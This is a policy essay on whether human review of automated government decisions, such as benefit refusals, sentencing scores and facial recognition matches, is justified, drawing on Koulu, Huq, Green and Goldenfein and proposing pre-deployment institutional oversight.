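The courteous official does offer something of value. Many people think that a person should deliver very bad news. In 2019 an American family objected after a doctor told a patient over a robot's video screen that he was dying. The doctor was human, so the family's complaint was about how the patient heard the news, not who had made the prognosis. Considerate treatment of this kind requires honesty but no power over the outcome. If the official lets the woman argue for half an hour without mentioning that the result is fixed, she is managing the woman's feelings. The official could avoid this by saying at the start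 that she can only explain why the agency refused the claim.

### Being heard and given reasons

Koulu (2020), in *Proceduralizing control and discretion*, identifies discretion and a human encounter as the two things law tacitly relies on people to contribute to legal decisions. The encounter gives substance to the right to be heard. People with a lot at stake should be able to put their case to whoever decides it, and they have been heard only if the decision-maker considered what they said. Written reasons help to prove that the decision-maker did so, particularly to those who lose.

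Written reasons, like an official's notes on a file, prove that the official considered the claimant's case only if they mention the claimant's own evidence, because a standard sentence about "all relevant circumstances" could appear in any letter. Koulu adds, drawing on Lind and Tyler's research on the psychology of procedural justice, that people may feel heard without written reasons if they were able to speak their mind.

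Huq's objections to this argument amount to a dilemma. If nothing the woman says can change the result, her wish to speak to a human being may be little more than an aesthetic preference about how to deal with the state. That preference may also be temporary, since children who grow up with machine decisions may find them normal. If what she says can change the result, the hearing is valuable because it corrects mistakes. The agency should then judge the hearing by the number of mistakes in the whole system, which human review may well increase.

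He applies this to a story told by the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. Catherine Taylor, a woman in Arkansas, wrongly failed an automated background check for federal housing assistance, and the error was discovered only because one conscientious person looked into it. Huq agrees that the case is troubling, but argues that people the system had correctly refused would also use a right to human review, and that reviewers would believe some of them. He would rather improve the data and the model for everyone, and correcting one case at a time might even delay that.

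Huq also points out that a hearing achieves little when the law makes only a few fixed facts relevant. A driver who exceeds a 50 mph limit gains nothing by explaining why she was in a hurry, although the explanation might matter under a rule to "drive reasonably". If the benefits act pays everyone who earns below a set amount, the woman can dispute her earnings figure but can't ask the official to weigh her wider circumstances.

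The dilemma is serious, but there may be a third possibility. Suppose a camera clearly films someone committing a crime. Most people think he should still have a trial, though it will almost certainly end in a conviction. One explanation is that a hearing must be *able* to change the result, but can have value even when it doesn't. A claimant whom the agency rightly refuses has still been heard if the official would have paid her on better evidence. Huq could reply that criminal trials are special. He accepts that the American right to a jury probably rules out machine verdicts on guilt, but he doesn't think this settles the moral question.

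Whether the perfect machine hears people depends on what hearing means. It considers everything a claimant submits and could send her specific reasons, but no human listens to her. Koulu accepts that a human encounter isn't always important and can be simulated to some extent. She thinks it becomes decisive in exceptional circumstances that a standard routine doesn't fit.

The courteous official does not give the woman a hearing. She listened and even agreed, but the decision didn't depend on anything the woman said. The woman may leave feeling that the agency heard her and therefore not appeal.

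### Legitimacy of public power

General rules sometimes give results that nobody intended, so someone needs discretion to respond to unusual cases. Discretion is dangerous, so whoever has it must also account for how they use it. Koulu argues that law assigns both the discretion and the responsibility to human decision-makers, and that people see human judgement as a source of legitimacy that machines can't supply. When officials become overseers, discretion moves to the system's designers, who set its criteria in advance and never meet the claimant.

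This mainly describes what law assumes, and the assumption could be wrong. The legal scholar T.R.S. Allan, whose work Huq discusses, makes a more direct moral argument. Allan argues that the law has a claim to citizens' allegiance because they can take part in its procedures as equals. Huq admits that he may not have a complete answer, but he isn't persuaded that a state must involve each person in its deliberations to be legitimate.

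The hardest problem for the argument is that discretion can also undermine legitimacy. American federal judges once had to follow sentencing guidelines, which Huq treats as a very simple algorithm. From 2005 the Supreme Court allowed judges to depart from them. Differences between judges' sentences then increased sharply, almost doubling in some places, and some studies also found larger racial disparities. If similar offenders receive different sentences because they had different judges, discretion has made their punishment harder to justify. Huq concedes that the judges may have been responding to relevant facts that the guidelines left out, but he doubts it.

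The argument from discretion also covers fewer decisions than it seems to. Koulu notes that courts and agencies already produce many routine decisions by applying standard solutions, and that internal guidelines limited officials' discretion long before the current systems. The argument is strongest where the law requires judgement, such as on whether a claimant had "good cause" to miss an appointment, but it gives little reason to have a person check whether a form arrived on time.

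Koulu also warns that if lawmakers value human oversight without asking what it is for, it could become an "empty procedural shell" that helps to justify automation without protecting anyone's rights. Oversight fits easily into existing procedures, and an agency can prove from its logs that somebody pressed a button. Verfassungsblog's *A Warm Body in the Loop* (2025) similarly asks what could serve as the benchmark for human involvement, if not decision quality and error rates.

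It would be hard to call the perfect machine illegitimate when it applies a fixed rule that parliament passed and courts can interpret. The question is harder for a term like "good cause", because reasonable people disagree about what it includes. A machine can be perfect only by some standard, which someone must have chosen when building it. If a software firm made that choice without telling anyone, there is a good case that it exercised public power without authority. The courteous official doesn't solve this problem, because she has no discretion.

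### Whether people find reviewed decisions fairer

Legitimacy can also mean that people accept a decision as fair, and the courteous official might be rather good at winning that acceptance. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues observe that law sometimes protects appearances. American judges must step aside from a case if they merely appear to be biased. But that rule adds to a duty to be impartial, whereas the courteous official would have the appearance of a power instead of the power itself.

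The evidence on whether people find reviewed decisions fairer is indirect. Huq cites work by Tyler and Huo, who found that people are more willing to defer to legal officials whom they see as fair and well-meaning. Nagin and Telep disputed the evidence for this effect in 2017. The research also concerned police officers and courts, who usually have some power over what happens next. Even if the effect is real, we can't infer from it how people react to an official who only presents a machine's decision.

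In a study of how people see algorithmic decisions by Binns and colleagues (2018), some participants thought it unfair in principle for a system to decide something important on the basis of past data. This suggests that they disliked machine decisions, but not that adding a human reviewer would remove the dislike. In a 2018 survey by the consulting firm Accenture, most patients preferred seeing a doctor in person to virtual care. Virtual care can also involve a human doctor, so this is little evidence of how patients see automation.

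People may be willing to give up a lot of accuracy to have humans make decisions. In 2018 the city of Flint, Michigan, stopped using a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes. According to Huq, the city returned to human decisions under pressure from the community, and its success rate was far lower. But the residents' reasons may have included distrust of the city as well as a view about fair procedure.

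An experiment could test the agency's case. Researchers would send the same refusal to three randomly chosen groups and ask them to rate its fairness. They would tell the first group that a machine decided alone, the second that an official had reviewed the decision and could have changed it, and the third only that an official had reviewed it. If the second and third groups gave the same ratings, an official's involvement might be enough to make a decision seem fair. The researchers could then tell the third group that the official had no power to change the decision, and ask again. A sharp fall in the ratings would suggest that the group's first ratings had depended on a mistaken belief that the official had that power.

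### Someone to answer for the decision

Someone wronged by an agency should be able to find a person who can explain what happened, accept any blame and put things right. A machine can't accept blame, but the official who approved its decision seems an obvious candidate. This could be a reason to require a reviewer for every important decision.

But it is fair to blame people only for what they could control. Elish (2019), whose definition Koulu quotes, uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which people wrongly hold someone responsible who had little control over an automated system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. A reviewer can likewise absorb the blame for a bad system, which then stays in use.

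*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) discusses a crash in March 2018 in which a self-driving car operated by Uber hit and killed a pedestrian crossing the road. An Uber employee sat at the wheel, ready to take over. The car had driven itself for 19 minutes without requiring anything from the operator.

| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 | The operator is looking down, allegedly at a phone |
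| 5.6 | The software first detects the pedestrian |
| 1.5 | The software predicts a collision, after misclassifying the pedestrian for 4.1 seconds |
| 0.2 | The software warns the operator |
| 0.02 | The operator takes the wheel |

The warning left the operator about as much time as a person needs to react. Chiodo and colleagues report that the operator bore criminal and civil liability and that the law did not hold Uber accountable. The operator probably deserved some blame, since someone watching the road might have seen the pedestrian and braked. But Uber had chosen software that couldn't classify a jaywalker and had given the operator a job that required staying alert while doing nothing.

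The courteous official had even less control, because she could not stop the decision. If the official's name is on the refusal letter, the woman who was refused may complain about her, and the agency may discipline the official for a decision she thought was wrong.

Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control?*, calls such arrangements "quasi-automation", in which people merely rubber-stamp the decisions of an otherwise fully automated system. His examples are self-driving cars, border searches based on passenger records, and content moderation on social media. He argues that most regulation is aimed at either a human or a machine, but not both. At the agency, the woman might complain about an automated decision and be told that an official made it, then complain about the official and be told that the official followed the system. The SCHUFA judgment and the Uber drivers' case have since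 made the first answer harder to give in the EU, but they do less to help an official who takes the blame.

People can also blame a machine for what a person did. If a platform's users believe that software removes posts, they will complain about the software even when a human moderator made the mistake. As Brennan-Marquez and colleagues note, more automation might then solve the problem.

Chiodo and colleagues argue that trying to solve these problems by involving the official more deeply has a drawback. They distinguish three kinds of arrangement, which they illustrate with a route planner. The driver may accept or reject a single route, choose from several routes at the end, or answer questions throughout the planning. At the agency, the third arrangement might mean that the official is prompted to enter whether the employer's letter is genuine, the model recalculates, and the official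 is then prompted to enter whether the woman has found other work.

The official learns something from each question about how the model is reaching its result, which makes the process easier to explain. But the result now depends on both her answers and the model's calculations, so if it is wrong, it may be unclear which caused the error. If she only approves the refusal at the end, it is clear who approved it, but she may have little idea why the model recommended it. Chiodo and colleagues call this trade-off between explaining a system and attributing responsibility "unavoidable".

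That is probably too strong. They argue from the structure of the arrangements and don't measure how often responsibility becomes untraceable. They accept that an organisation can record the questions and answers, but say that the effect of each answer may remain unknown. Sometimes the agency could find out by changing one answer and running the calculation again. Responsibility can also seem clearer than it is when one person approves a decision, because that person may not have controlled the outcome.

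The trade-off also matters less if the law doesn't need to find one responsible individual. Chiodo and colleagues refer to British cases about workers who developed mesothelioma, a deadly disease, after several employers had exposed them to asbestos. Nobody could prove which exposure caused the disease, so each employer was liable in proportion to its share of the exposure. A court could divide liability between an agency and its software supplier in a similar way, and the woman would get compensation even if nobody could trace the error to a particular click.

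The perfect machine makes no mistakes under the benefits act, so no one can be blamed for an error. A claimant can still demand that someone defend the rules and the choice to automate them. A minister or the head of the agency can defend both without reviewing individual claims. Answerability therefore requires a person with control over the system, but not necessarily a reviewer for each decision.

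### What kind of power the reasons require

Some of these reasons are versions of the same idea that make quite different demands on the official.

| Reason | Must the official have power over the outcome? | What else does she need? |
|---|---|---|
| Considerate treatment | No | Time, tact and honesty about her role |
| Judgement by an equal | Yes | Some understanding of the claimant's situation |
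| Being heard | Yes | The file, and time to consider what the claimant says |
| Lawful use of discretion | Yes | Freedom to make exceptions, and a duty to justify them |
| Public acceptance | Perhaps not, until people discover that she has none | Visibility |
| Answerability for a particular decision | Yes | Enough information and time to make the blame fair |

An official who has five minutes and sees only a score has legal power over the outcome, but she can't provide a hearing or fairly be held responsible for the result. These reasons for oversight therefore depend on whether she can deal with the case in front of her, but they don't require her to be more accurate than the model on average.

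In the earlier example, an official reviewed 10,000 outputs, corrected 400 errors and added 450. If she read every file and took each claimant's arguments seriously, she gave 10,000 people a hearing, but her review also led to 50 more errors overall. Someone who values hearings could reasonably accept 50 more errors, but would find it harder to accept 500. Accuracy still matters in judging the review, even though it isn't the review's purpose.

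Hearing a claimant also takes a minimum level of skill. An official who overturns refusals at random has power and may spend an hour on every file, but she isn't hearing claimants any more than the courteous official is, because her decisions don't depend on what they tell her. The woman is heard only if the official would respond to the employer's letter because of what it proves.

### Whether a general right follows

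Huq concludes that none of the usual justifications supports a general right to a human decision. He proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which people could enforce in court. Under that right, the woman's complaint would be that the agency used a flawed system, and it wouldn't matter whether an official had seen her file. He adds that a mistake doesn't by itself prove a system is unjust, since criminal courts also accept some risk of convicting innocent people.

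His conclusion is most convincing for a right that covers every significant decision. Many of his objections are weaker if the right applies only where the law leaves room for judgement and the consequences are serious. He also examines the justifications one by one, but respect and a hearing together might be worth 50 additional errors even if neither would be on its own.

Adams-Prassl, in *The Right to a Human Decision*, considers possible purposes of the right in Article 22 of the GDPR, from accurate decisions to individual dignity, and concludes that the right "has failed on all counts". He recommends that the law foster human agency by involving people before, after and above the loop instead of relying on a general right to a human in it.

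This criticism differs from Huq's. A right can be justified and still fail because agencies give officials too little time or nobody enforces it. Better legislation might fix that, but it couldn't justify a general right that was unjustified to begin with. For example, the courteous official had the time, the letter and the correct view of the case, and a law could require the agency to let her grant the claim.

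## The argument that oversight's role is mainly political

Legislatures keep enacting new versions of the right to a human decision, which is strange if the right has failed as badly as Adams-Prassl claims. Lobel (2024) starts from a similar puzzle in *Automation Rights*. She sees significant evidence that automation is effective in fields such as health care, transport and public administration, yet lawmakers are inclined to require a human in the loop, and more so as the stakes rise.

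Oversight may survive because it is useful to governments and organisations in ways that have little to do with the quality of decisions. Jake Goldenfein of the University of Melbourne has developed a version of this idea. In his chapter "Lost in the loop", in the collection *Global Governance by Data* (2026), he asks who the "human" in the loop is. He makes the wider argument in the abstract of another paper, *Three legal forms of human oversight of AI and ADM* (automated decision-making).

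### From failure to another function

Goldenfein finds several goals for oversight in earlier writing, including better system performance, human agency and a clear place for responsibility. He doubts that oversight achieves them. In outline, the argument goes:

1. Oversight does not reliably improve decisions.
2. It does not give people real control over automated systems, and it makes them answer for things they could not control.
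3. Legislatures keep requiring it anyway.
4. So its main role must be something else.

Goldenfein proposes that oversight rules function as a "managerial instrument". An organisation's managers want to comply with regulation, run systems efficiently and limit liability, but these aims often conflict. A legal duty to involve a person can help managers balance them.

This is narrower than political utility, which also includes winning public acceptance for automation and settling conflicts between groups such as employers and unions. The same oversight rule can help the head of the welfare agency with the managerial problem of deciding whose name goes on a refusal letter, and help a minister with the political problem of assuring parliament that officials will check the model.

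### Three jobs for the human

Goldenfein distinguishes three legal forms of oversight by how organisations arrange the work. The law may require a person as a "final decision-maker", a "system operator" or a "supply chain input". The examples in the table are invented because his abstract gives none.

| Legal form | At the welfare agency | What its managers might gain |
|---|---|---|
| Final decision-maker | An official signs every refusal | A lawful decision, and a named person to blame for it |
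| System operator | One trained employee watches the model's results and can halt it | Few staff for many claims, and training records to show inspectors |
| Supply chain input | A contractor's staff check refusals for a fee per file | Review that the agency can buy or cancel, and a contract that may pass on the cost of mistakes |

The final decision-maker resembles the official in laws that reserve a decision to a person, such as Canada's directive at its higher impact levels. The system operator resembles the overseer in the EU's AI Act. "Supply chain input" is harder to interpret, but it seems to mean that an organisation can buy human review much as it buys data or electricity. For example, a platform that must involve qualified staff in handling complaints under the Digital Services Act might pay a firm in another country a fixed price per complaint.

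This classification depends on the overseer's relationship with the organisation, so one statute can lead to more than one form of oversight. In Washington State, where a physician must review algorithmic denials of healthcare, an insurer might employ physicians to make the decisions or buy reviews in bulk from a staffing firm. The patient gets a physician's review either way, but if the staffing firm wants the insurer to renew its contract, the firm's physicians may have less reason to disagree with the insurer's software.

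### Green's survey of 41 policies

Much of the evidence for the first and third steps comes from *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022). Green collected 41 documents from around the world that prescribe or recommend oversight of algorithms in government. Of these, 23 are passed or proposed laws, eight are official guidance, and ten are about controversial American risk assessments used in criminal justice and child welfare.

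Green sorted the documents by the principle each one emphasises. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven require human input to be "meaningful". All ten documents on the American risk assessments emphasise discretion. The company that developed COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will be arrested again, wrote that staff should override the tool's scores "as appropriate".

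The twenty laws on "solely" automated decisions are not fully independent of one another. Eleven are the GDPR, a related EU directive on law enforcement, and the national laws implementing the GDPR in eight member states and the United Kingdom. The rest come from places as varied as Argentina, Kenya, Brazil and Québec, but Green notes that privacy laws often follow a prominent model. He also chose documents because they discuss human involvement, so his survey can't show what share of all laws on government algorithms require it.

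Green argues that people can't reliably do what human oversight policies require, and that the policies then legitimise faulty algorithms by making them look safe.

For the first flaw, he draws partly on research about automation bias and reviewers' mistakes that other critics of oversight also use, but adds evidence from policing and the courts. London police officers who used live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were, so at least two-thirds of the matches they accepted were false. American judges made the opposite mistake, often overriding recommendations to release defendants before trial. They were also often harsher towards Black defendants than towards white defendants with the same risk score.

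### How firm the premises are

The first step of the argument is sound as long as it includes the word "reliably". Goldenfein claims more boldly that studies "consistently" indicate that oversight doesn't improve system performance. But in the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues combined, people did improve on AI at tasks where they were already better than it.

His claim is also hard to reconcile with his complaint that this research draws general conclusions from "highly stylised experiments and simulations". If the experiments are too artificial to generalise from, they can't prove that oversight either fails or succeeds in real offices. Goldenfein could instead claim only that nobody has shown that oversight generally works. That is easier to defend, but it makes the laws less puzzling, because a legislature without good evidence either way might reasonably guess that oversight helps.

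In *Humans Out of the Loop*, Himmelreich (2026) gives a reason to expect failure outside the laboratory too. He argues that people who receive advice from AI mistake difficult cases for easy ones, and so follow the advice least when it would help them most. He concludes that they should commit in advance to defer to AI. This works only if the AI system is better than they are at those difficult cases. The unemployed woman's claim is a poor candidate for such a commitment, because the model has not processed the letter that makes it difficult.

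Goldenfein overstates the second step when he says that oversight "cannot subordinate automation to human agency". ADM+S's *Humans, Machines, and Decision Responsibility*, which summarises a research project he leads, is more cautious. It describes the human in the loop as "sometimes" a rubber stamp, which separates accountability from the places where organisations really make decisions. An official who can read the employer's letter and grant the claim has real control over that decision. She has no control over the agency's choice of model or its purpose, and Goldenfein might reply that this is the control that matters. But he would then be objecting that oversight gives people too little control, rather than none.

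On the third step, legislatures do keep requiring oversight, though not everywhere. Britain relaxed its limits on solely automated decisions in 2025, and many Australian statutes let computers make decisions. Green also notes that some regulators, including Canada's privacy commissioner, stopped calling for GDPR-style restrictions once it became clear how easily token human approval gets around them.

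### Making automation acceptable

Governments that automate decisions often meet resistance. Green mentions US protesters with signs reading "Families over Algorithms". He thinks human oversight appeals to policymakers because it looks like a responsible compromise that combines a machine's consistency with a person's flexibility.

Companies and governments use oversight to reassure people in this way. Axios (2025) reports in *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now* that technology leaders respond to fears that AI will eliminate jobs or make mistakes by promising that there will always be humans in the loop. According to a post on Notice & Comment, the blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation, critics who object that a use of AI in American rulemaking involves value judgements are also told not to worry because a person will be in the loop.

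The reassurance may well work. The students in Sele and Chugunova's experiment were more willing to use a model's recommendations if they could change them, although their changes didn't improve the predictions.

In *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court gave oversight as a reason for letting judges consider scores from the COMPAS algorithm when sentencing. The court was worried about errors, bias and due process, but it ruled that scores could inform a sentence as long as judges used their own discretion and didn't let the scores determine it. Each score also had to come with a list of concerns about the tool. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score.

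Green considers this reasoning circular, because a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, and there is no point in giving it to judges if it may never do so. He is right that the warnings left judges with conflicting guidance, but the contradiction isn't quite as stark as he suggests. A judge can weigh a score alongside the offence and the defendant's history, so that it tips a close case without determining the sentence by itself. The court's remark about Loomis's sentence also concerned only that case, so it does not imply that scores may never make a difference.

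Green's more important objection is that judicial discretion did nothing about the court's underlying worry, the quality of the tool. If the court wouldn't allow COMPAS without a judge's oversight, it needed evidence that judges would catch the tool's mistakes, and he finds very little.

The false sense of security can make decisions worse even when reviewers improve on the model. Suppose the welfare agency's officials make 1,500 errors in 10,000 claims when they work without a model. A poor model makes 2,500 errors alone, and officials who review its decisions reduce this to 2,000. A trial that compared the model with and without review would show that review helps, because it removes 500 errors. But if parliament would never have allowed the model without review, the promise of oversight has led to 500 more errors than before.

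### Deciding who takes the blame

Green also argues that oversight lets governments and vendors promote an algorithm while avoiding responsibility for its failures. The Austrian employment service, for example, used an algorithm to help decide what support to offer job seekers. The service praised the algorithm as objective and precise, but when the public became concerned, it called the algorithm a mere "second opinion" that staff had to review. An agency can take credit for adopting such a system if it does well and blame the staff if it does badly.

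Something like this happened in Detroit, where police arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system misidentified him. The three companies that had produced the system blamed the investigators. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work" on national television and said that facial recognition hadn't failed. The detective and the commanding officer faced discipline. Yet the chief had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and the department had chosen to use it. Most of the suspects it was used on were Black.

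When a system is wrong most of the time, almost any check improves accuracy. Suppose a police facial recognition system produces 100 matches and four are right. An investigator who tossed a coin over each match would on average reject 48 false matches and two true ones, cutting errors from 96 to 50. Judged by decision quality alone, this random review would be well worth having. But 48 innocent people would still be suspects, and the police chief could still claim that a human checked every match. Review is easiest to defend on accuracy grounds when the system is very poor, which is also when the organisation has the least excuse for using it. Green would ban police facial recognition altogether.

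He adds that oversight would reduce the accountability of agency leaders even if reviewers were good at it. Whether it would depends on the rest of the law. The Dutch regulator fined Uber rather than the members of its risk team, and the AI Act imposes its duties on providers and deployers. A law can require a reviewer and still hold the agency liable for giving her a bad model or only ninety seconds per file. Accountability is more likely to suffer where an organisation can defend itself by saying that a person made the final decision.

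### What Green and Goldenfein disagree about

Green and Goldenfein agree on much of the evidence but ask different questions. Green asks whether oversight policies protect people from bad algorithms. He concludes that they don't and that governments should rely on institutional oversight instead. Goldenfein asks what the policies do for the organisations that must follow them. Both could be right, since a rule that does little to protect claimants may still be useful to managers.

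Green's claim that oversight legitimises faulty systems is also about the effects of oversight. A legislature that sincerely wants to protect people may still, by requiring oversight, help an agency justify using a bad model. Green's criticism therefore doesn't depend on Goldenfein's explanation of why the rules persist.

Goldenfein and Green would probably disagree about method. Goldenfein complains that researchers treat oversight as one generic thing, and Green combines evidence about police officers, judges and laboratory participants to assess policies on all kinds of government decisions. Green also defines human oversight as a person's judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a particular prediction or decision. This covers Goldenfein's final decision-maker but leaves out much of what a system operator does, such as noticing that refusals have jumped among people who recently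 lost their jobs. Evidence that judges override risk scores badly is therefore only weak evidence about how well an operator monitors weekly refusal rates.

### Who wanted the American workplace laws

Recent American laws and bills on work and the professions are a useful test of the political argument because some of their supporters are known. According to Khan's survey, unions or professional associations support much of this legislation.

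*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) examines how law governs systems that combine people and algorithms. It includes protecting jobs among the purposes a human can serve, and calls this the "warm body" role. A nurses' association has an obvious interest in a bill like the one in Illinois, and might support it because it protects members' work. The association might also believe that patients are safer with nurses. We can't tell from its support alone which reason matters more.

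The content of the bills is better evidence of their supporters' motives. If supporters only wanted to protect jobs, they could settle for a rule that one of their members must sign every decision. The California employment bill would require reviewers to compile their own evidence about a worker, which improves the review but also creates work, so it fits either motive. An earlier version of the California bill on critical infrastructure is stronger evidence, because it would have banned performance metrics that might pressure workers into accepting a model's recommendations. Such a ban creates few jobs but makes it easier for workers to disagree with the model, so somebody apparently wanted workers to be able to override it in practice. The later version kept the workers' authority to override the model but dropped the ban.

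Businesses can be expected to want less demanding review, and the US Chamber of Commerce did object to Colorado's stricter draft rules.

This pattern fits the idea that oversight reconciles rival interests. The employer gets to use the software, while the workers keep a role in the decision. Both sides can accept the term "human review" while still arguing about what it means. But the unions don't seem to have been trying to make automation acceptable, because the bills they support mostly restrict it. The idea also doesn't explain the Texas law that prohibits algorithms in healthcare denials altogether.

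The pattern also counts against the idea that these laws were passed because they are useful to managers, since managers don't seem to have asked for most of them. Managers may still benefit once the laws are in place. An insurer that has to involve a physician can point to the physician's signature when a patient complains, and a worker with "unimpeded authority" to override a model is easier to blame for failing to override it.

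A list of supporters is limited evidence, though. A union can endorse a bill that a legislator wrote for other reasons, and opponents may have shaped the final text more than supporters did. Establishing who obtained which clause, and what they gave up for it, would require drafts, amendments and lobbying records.

### Other reasons why the laws persist

Even if oversight often fails, legislatures may keep requiring it because they copy one another, rather than because it is politically useful. A legislator can copy a well-known statute without having a view on who should take the blame for a faulty algorithm. France's rule of 1978 preceded the EU directive of 1995, which preceded the GDPR, and the GDPR then became a model for countries outside Europe. South Africa passed its version in 2013, after the draft GDPR appeared.

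Copying explains the older rules on "solely" automated decisions well but the newer laws poorly. The AI Act requires overseers to be able to stay aware of automation bias, and Colorado's reviewers must not default to the system's output, but neither requirement comes from the 1978 rule.

These additions suggest that lawmakers believe in oversight and are trying to make it work. In *Better together? Human oversight as means to achieve fairness in the European AI Act governance*, Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) identify three ways human oversight is supposed to make AI fairer. People can correct errors and bias, be accountable when a machine can't, and bring empathy to a case. For example, a teacher might learn that a failing student has been caring for siblings at home. Corrêa and colleagues find that the AI Act only partly puts these aims into practice, but the Act's stated purpose for oversight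 is to prevent or reduce risks to people.

A legislature's stated purpose is weak evidence of its motives, because one that only wanted cover for automation would state the same purpose. How lawmakers respond to criticism is better evidence. The seven documents in Green's survey that call for "meaningful" involvement do so because their drafters recognised that nominal human involvement isn't enough, and drafters who wanted only the appearance of control would have had little reason to add that requirement. On the other hand, Green finds that policymakers rarely cite evidence that oversight works, and that those who discuss the research usually worry that people rely too much on algorithms. These policymakers may know about the problem and sincerely but wrongly expect better training or design to solve it.

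Crootof and colleagues describe a mistake of this kind, which they call the "MABA-MABA trap". The name comes from lists of what "men are better at" and what "machines are better at". Policymakers worry that an algorithm lacks some human ability, such as recognising an unusual case, so they add a person who has it. They forget that the person may not be able to use that ability in her new job. The welfare official can recognise an unusual claim when she reads the whole file, but not when she sees only a score. If this is why legislatures require oversight, the laws persist because the mistake is appealing, and any benefit to managers is a side effect.

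The side effect could still help to explain which rules survive. Organisations have more reason to fight an expensive duty than one they can satisfy cheaply or use to protect themselves. When Colorado replaced its AI statute, it dropped impact assessments and a duty of care but included a qualified right to human review. Political bargaining may have favoured oversight over costlier duties, but legislators may instead have thought human review was better value, so the example is suggestive at most.

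The argument better explains why oversight rules last than why legislatures adopt them. France's 1978 ban on automated profiles in court judgments, for example, can hardly have been meant to help courts use such profiles.

### When political usefulness is a good reason

Explaining why a rule persists doesn't justify it. If an oversight requirement persists because it lets agencies blame junior staff, that is a reason to repeal or rewrite it. But some political effects are valuable, and making automation acceptable may be one of them.

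Suppose again that officials without a model make 1,500 errors in 10,000 claims. This time the agency has a better model, which makes 1,000 errors alone and 1,050 when officials review it. Review adds 50 errors to the model's output. But if the public won't accept the model without review, the agency must choose between officials working without the model, who make 1,500 errors, and the reviewed model, which makes 1,050. Requiring review then prevents 450 errors by making the model acceptable.

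With the poor model, the same reassurance led to 500 more errors. The value of public acceptance therefore depends on whether the system is good. Decision quality still matters under the political argument, but the relevant comparison is between the reviewed model and whatever the agency would have done otherwise, rather than between the model with and without an official.

Settling a conflict between workers and employers can also be valuable in itself. A union might openly defend a review requirement as a way to slow job losses, and a parliament might agree. The parliament would then have to compare the requirement with other ways of helping those workers, such as retraining or longer notice periods. It should also consider the claimants, who may wait longer for decisions and had no part in the agreement.

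### Once the public knows

If people accept the better model because they think officials catch its errors, they may stop accepting it when they learn that officials add more errors than they remove. The requirement would then prevent the 450 errors only as long as the public did not know this. A government that knew and said nothing would be deceiving the people whose consent it wanted.

It is hard to predict how people would react to learning that human oversight doesn't improve decisions. Sele and Chugunova's participants never learned that their changes weren't helping, and they might not have been more willing to use an adjustable model if they had. The residents of Flint, by contrast, pressed for human decisions even when that meant less accuracy, though perhaps because they distrusted the city.

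Some political benefits of oversight don't depend on people mistakenly believing that it improves decisions. A physician keeps her job whether or not patients think she improves on the software. A compromise between a union and an employer can last even if both know the review isn't very accurate, since accuracy may not be why either agreed to it. People might also still value an official who listens to them and can change the result, even if they know she makes mistakes.

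Blame is different, because knowledge can shift it back to the organisation. As long as everyone assumes that reviewers catch errors, an agency can plausibly say that its official should have noticed the letter. Once an audit shows that officials with ninety seconds per file miss most such letters, it is much harder to treat her as careless, because the agency knew that its check didn't work and kept using it.

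An agency that benefits from the belief that oversight works has a reason not to measure how well its officials review automated decisions. Without figures on how many errors officials correct and how many they add, neither the minister nor the public can find out whether that belief is false, and the agency can truthfully say that it has no evidence of a problem.

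## What lawmakers could require instead

An agency that never measures how well its officials' reviews work can keep using a poor model for years. A legislature could prevent this by requiring the agency to produce this evidence before it uses the model.

### Evidence and approval before use

Green proposes such a rule and calls it "institutional oversight". An agency that wanted to use an algorithm for high-stakes decisions would first have to publish a report justifying both the algorithm and any human review of it. It couldn't use the algorithm until the public had reviewed and approved the report.

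The report would first have to show that the use is acceptable. Green thinks some uses, such as predictive policing, violate people's rights however accurate the software is. For other uses, the agency would consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. An algorithm is trustworthy if it has passed rigorous tests on the particular task and outsiders can inspect its code, training data and development, regardless of whether officials trust it. Higher-stakes decisions require stronger evidence of trustworthiness.

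| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | People make most or all decisions, with an algorithm's help where rigorous research shows a benefit | People make all decisions |
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | The algorithm makes most or all decisions | People make most or all decisions, with the algorithm's help where rigorous research shows a benefit |

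Finding out whether the woman has a job takes little discretion, but the model isn't trustworthy while it relies on an outdated payroll register. Officials should therefore decide her claim, and the agency could keep the model only if a trial showed that it helped them decide. If the agency fixed the register and the model then passed its tests, the model could decide most such claims. Green warns that too much human involvement could then make decisions worse. Officials would still decide whether a claimant had "good cause" to miss an appointment, however accurate the model became.

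A benefits system in Michigan shows why the order matters. According to Crootof and colleagues, the state's unemployment agency used software called MIDAS to detect fraud. MIDAS sent questionnaires to online or postal mailboxes that people often didn't check. If they didn't reply, it charged them with fraud and began to take money from their wages and tax refunds, all without human involvement. An audit later found that 93% of these findings were wrong. Where a person had reviewed the case, 44% were still wrong.

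The reviewed cases may have differed from the others, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the reviewers. After a class action, the state agreed to involve a person in every fraud finding. Under Green's proposal, involving a person wouldn't be enough, because a 44% error rate is a reason not to use the system. A trial on a few hundred old cases could have revealed the problem before the agency took anyone's wages.

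Green's proposal can do harm when the model is good, because the agency must wait for approval before using it. In an earlier example, officials working alone made 1,500 errors in 10,000 claims, and officials reviewing a better model made 1,050. The agency therefore makes 450 avoidable errors for every 10,000 claims it decides while it waits, even though the officials never had to pass a similar test. A legislature could reduce the harm from this delay by setting a deadline for the review or allowing a limited trial.

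Public approval may also be a poor guide to quality. Most voters don't expect to claim income support, so they might approve a harsh fraud detector for benefit claims that they would reject for their own tax returns.

### The official and the model as one system

An agency can know that review fails without knowing how to fix it. Crootof and colleagues advise lawmakers to regulate the person, the software and the organisation together.

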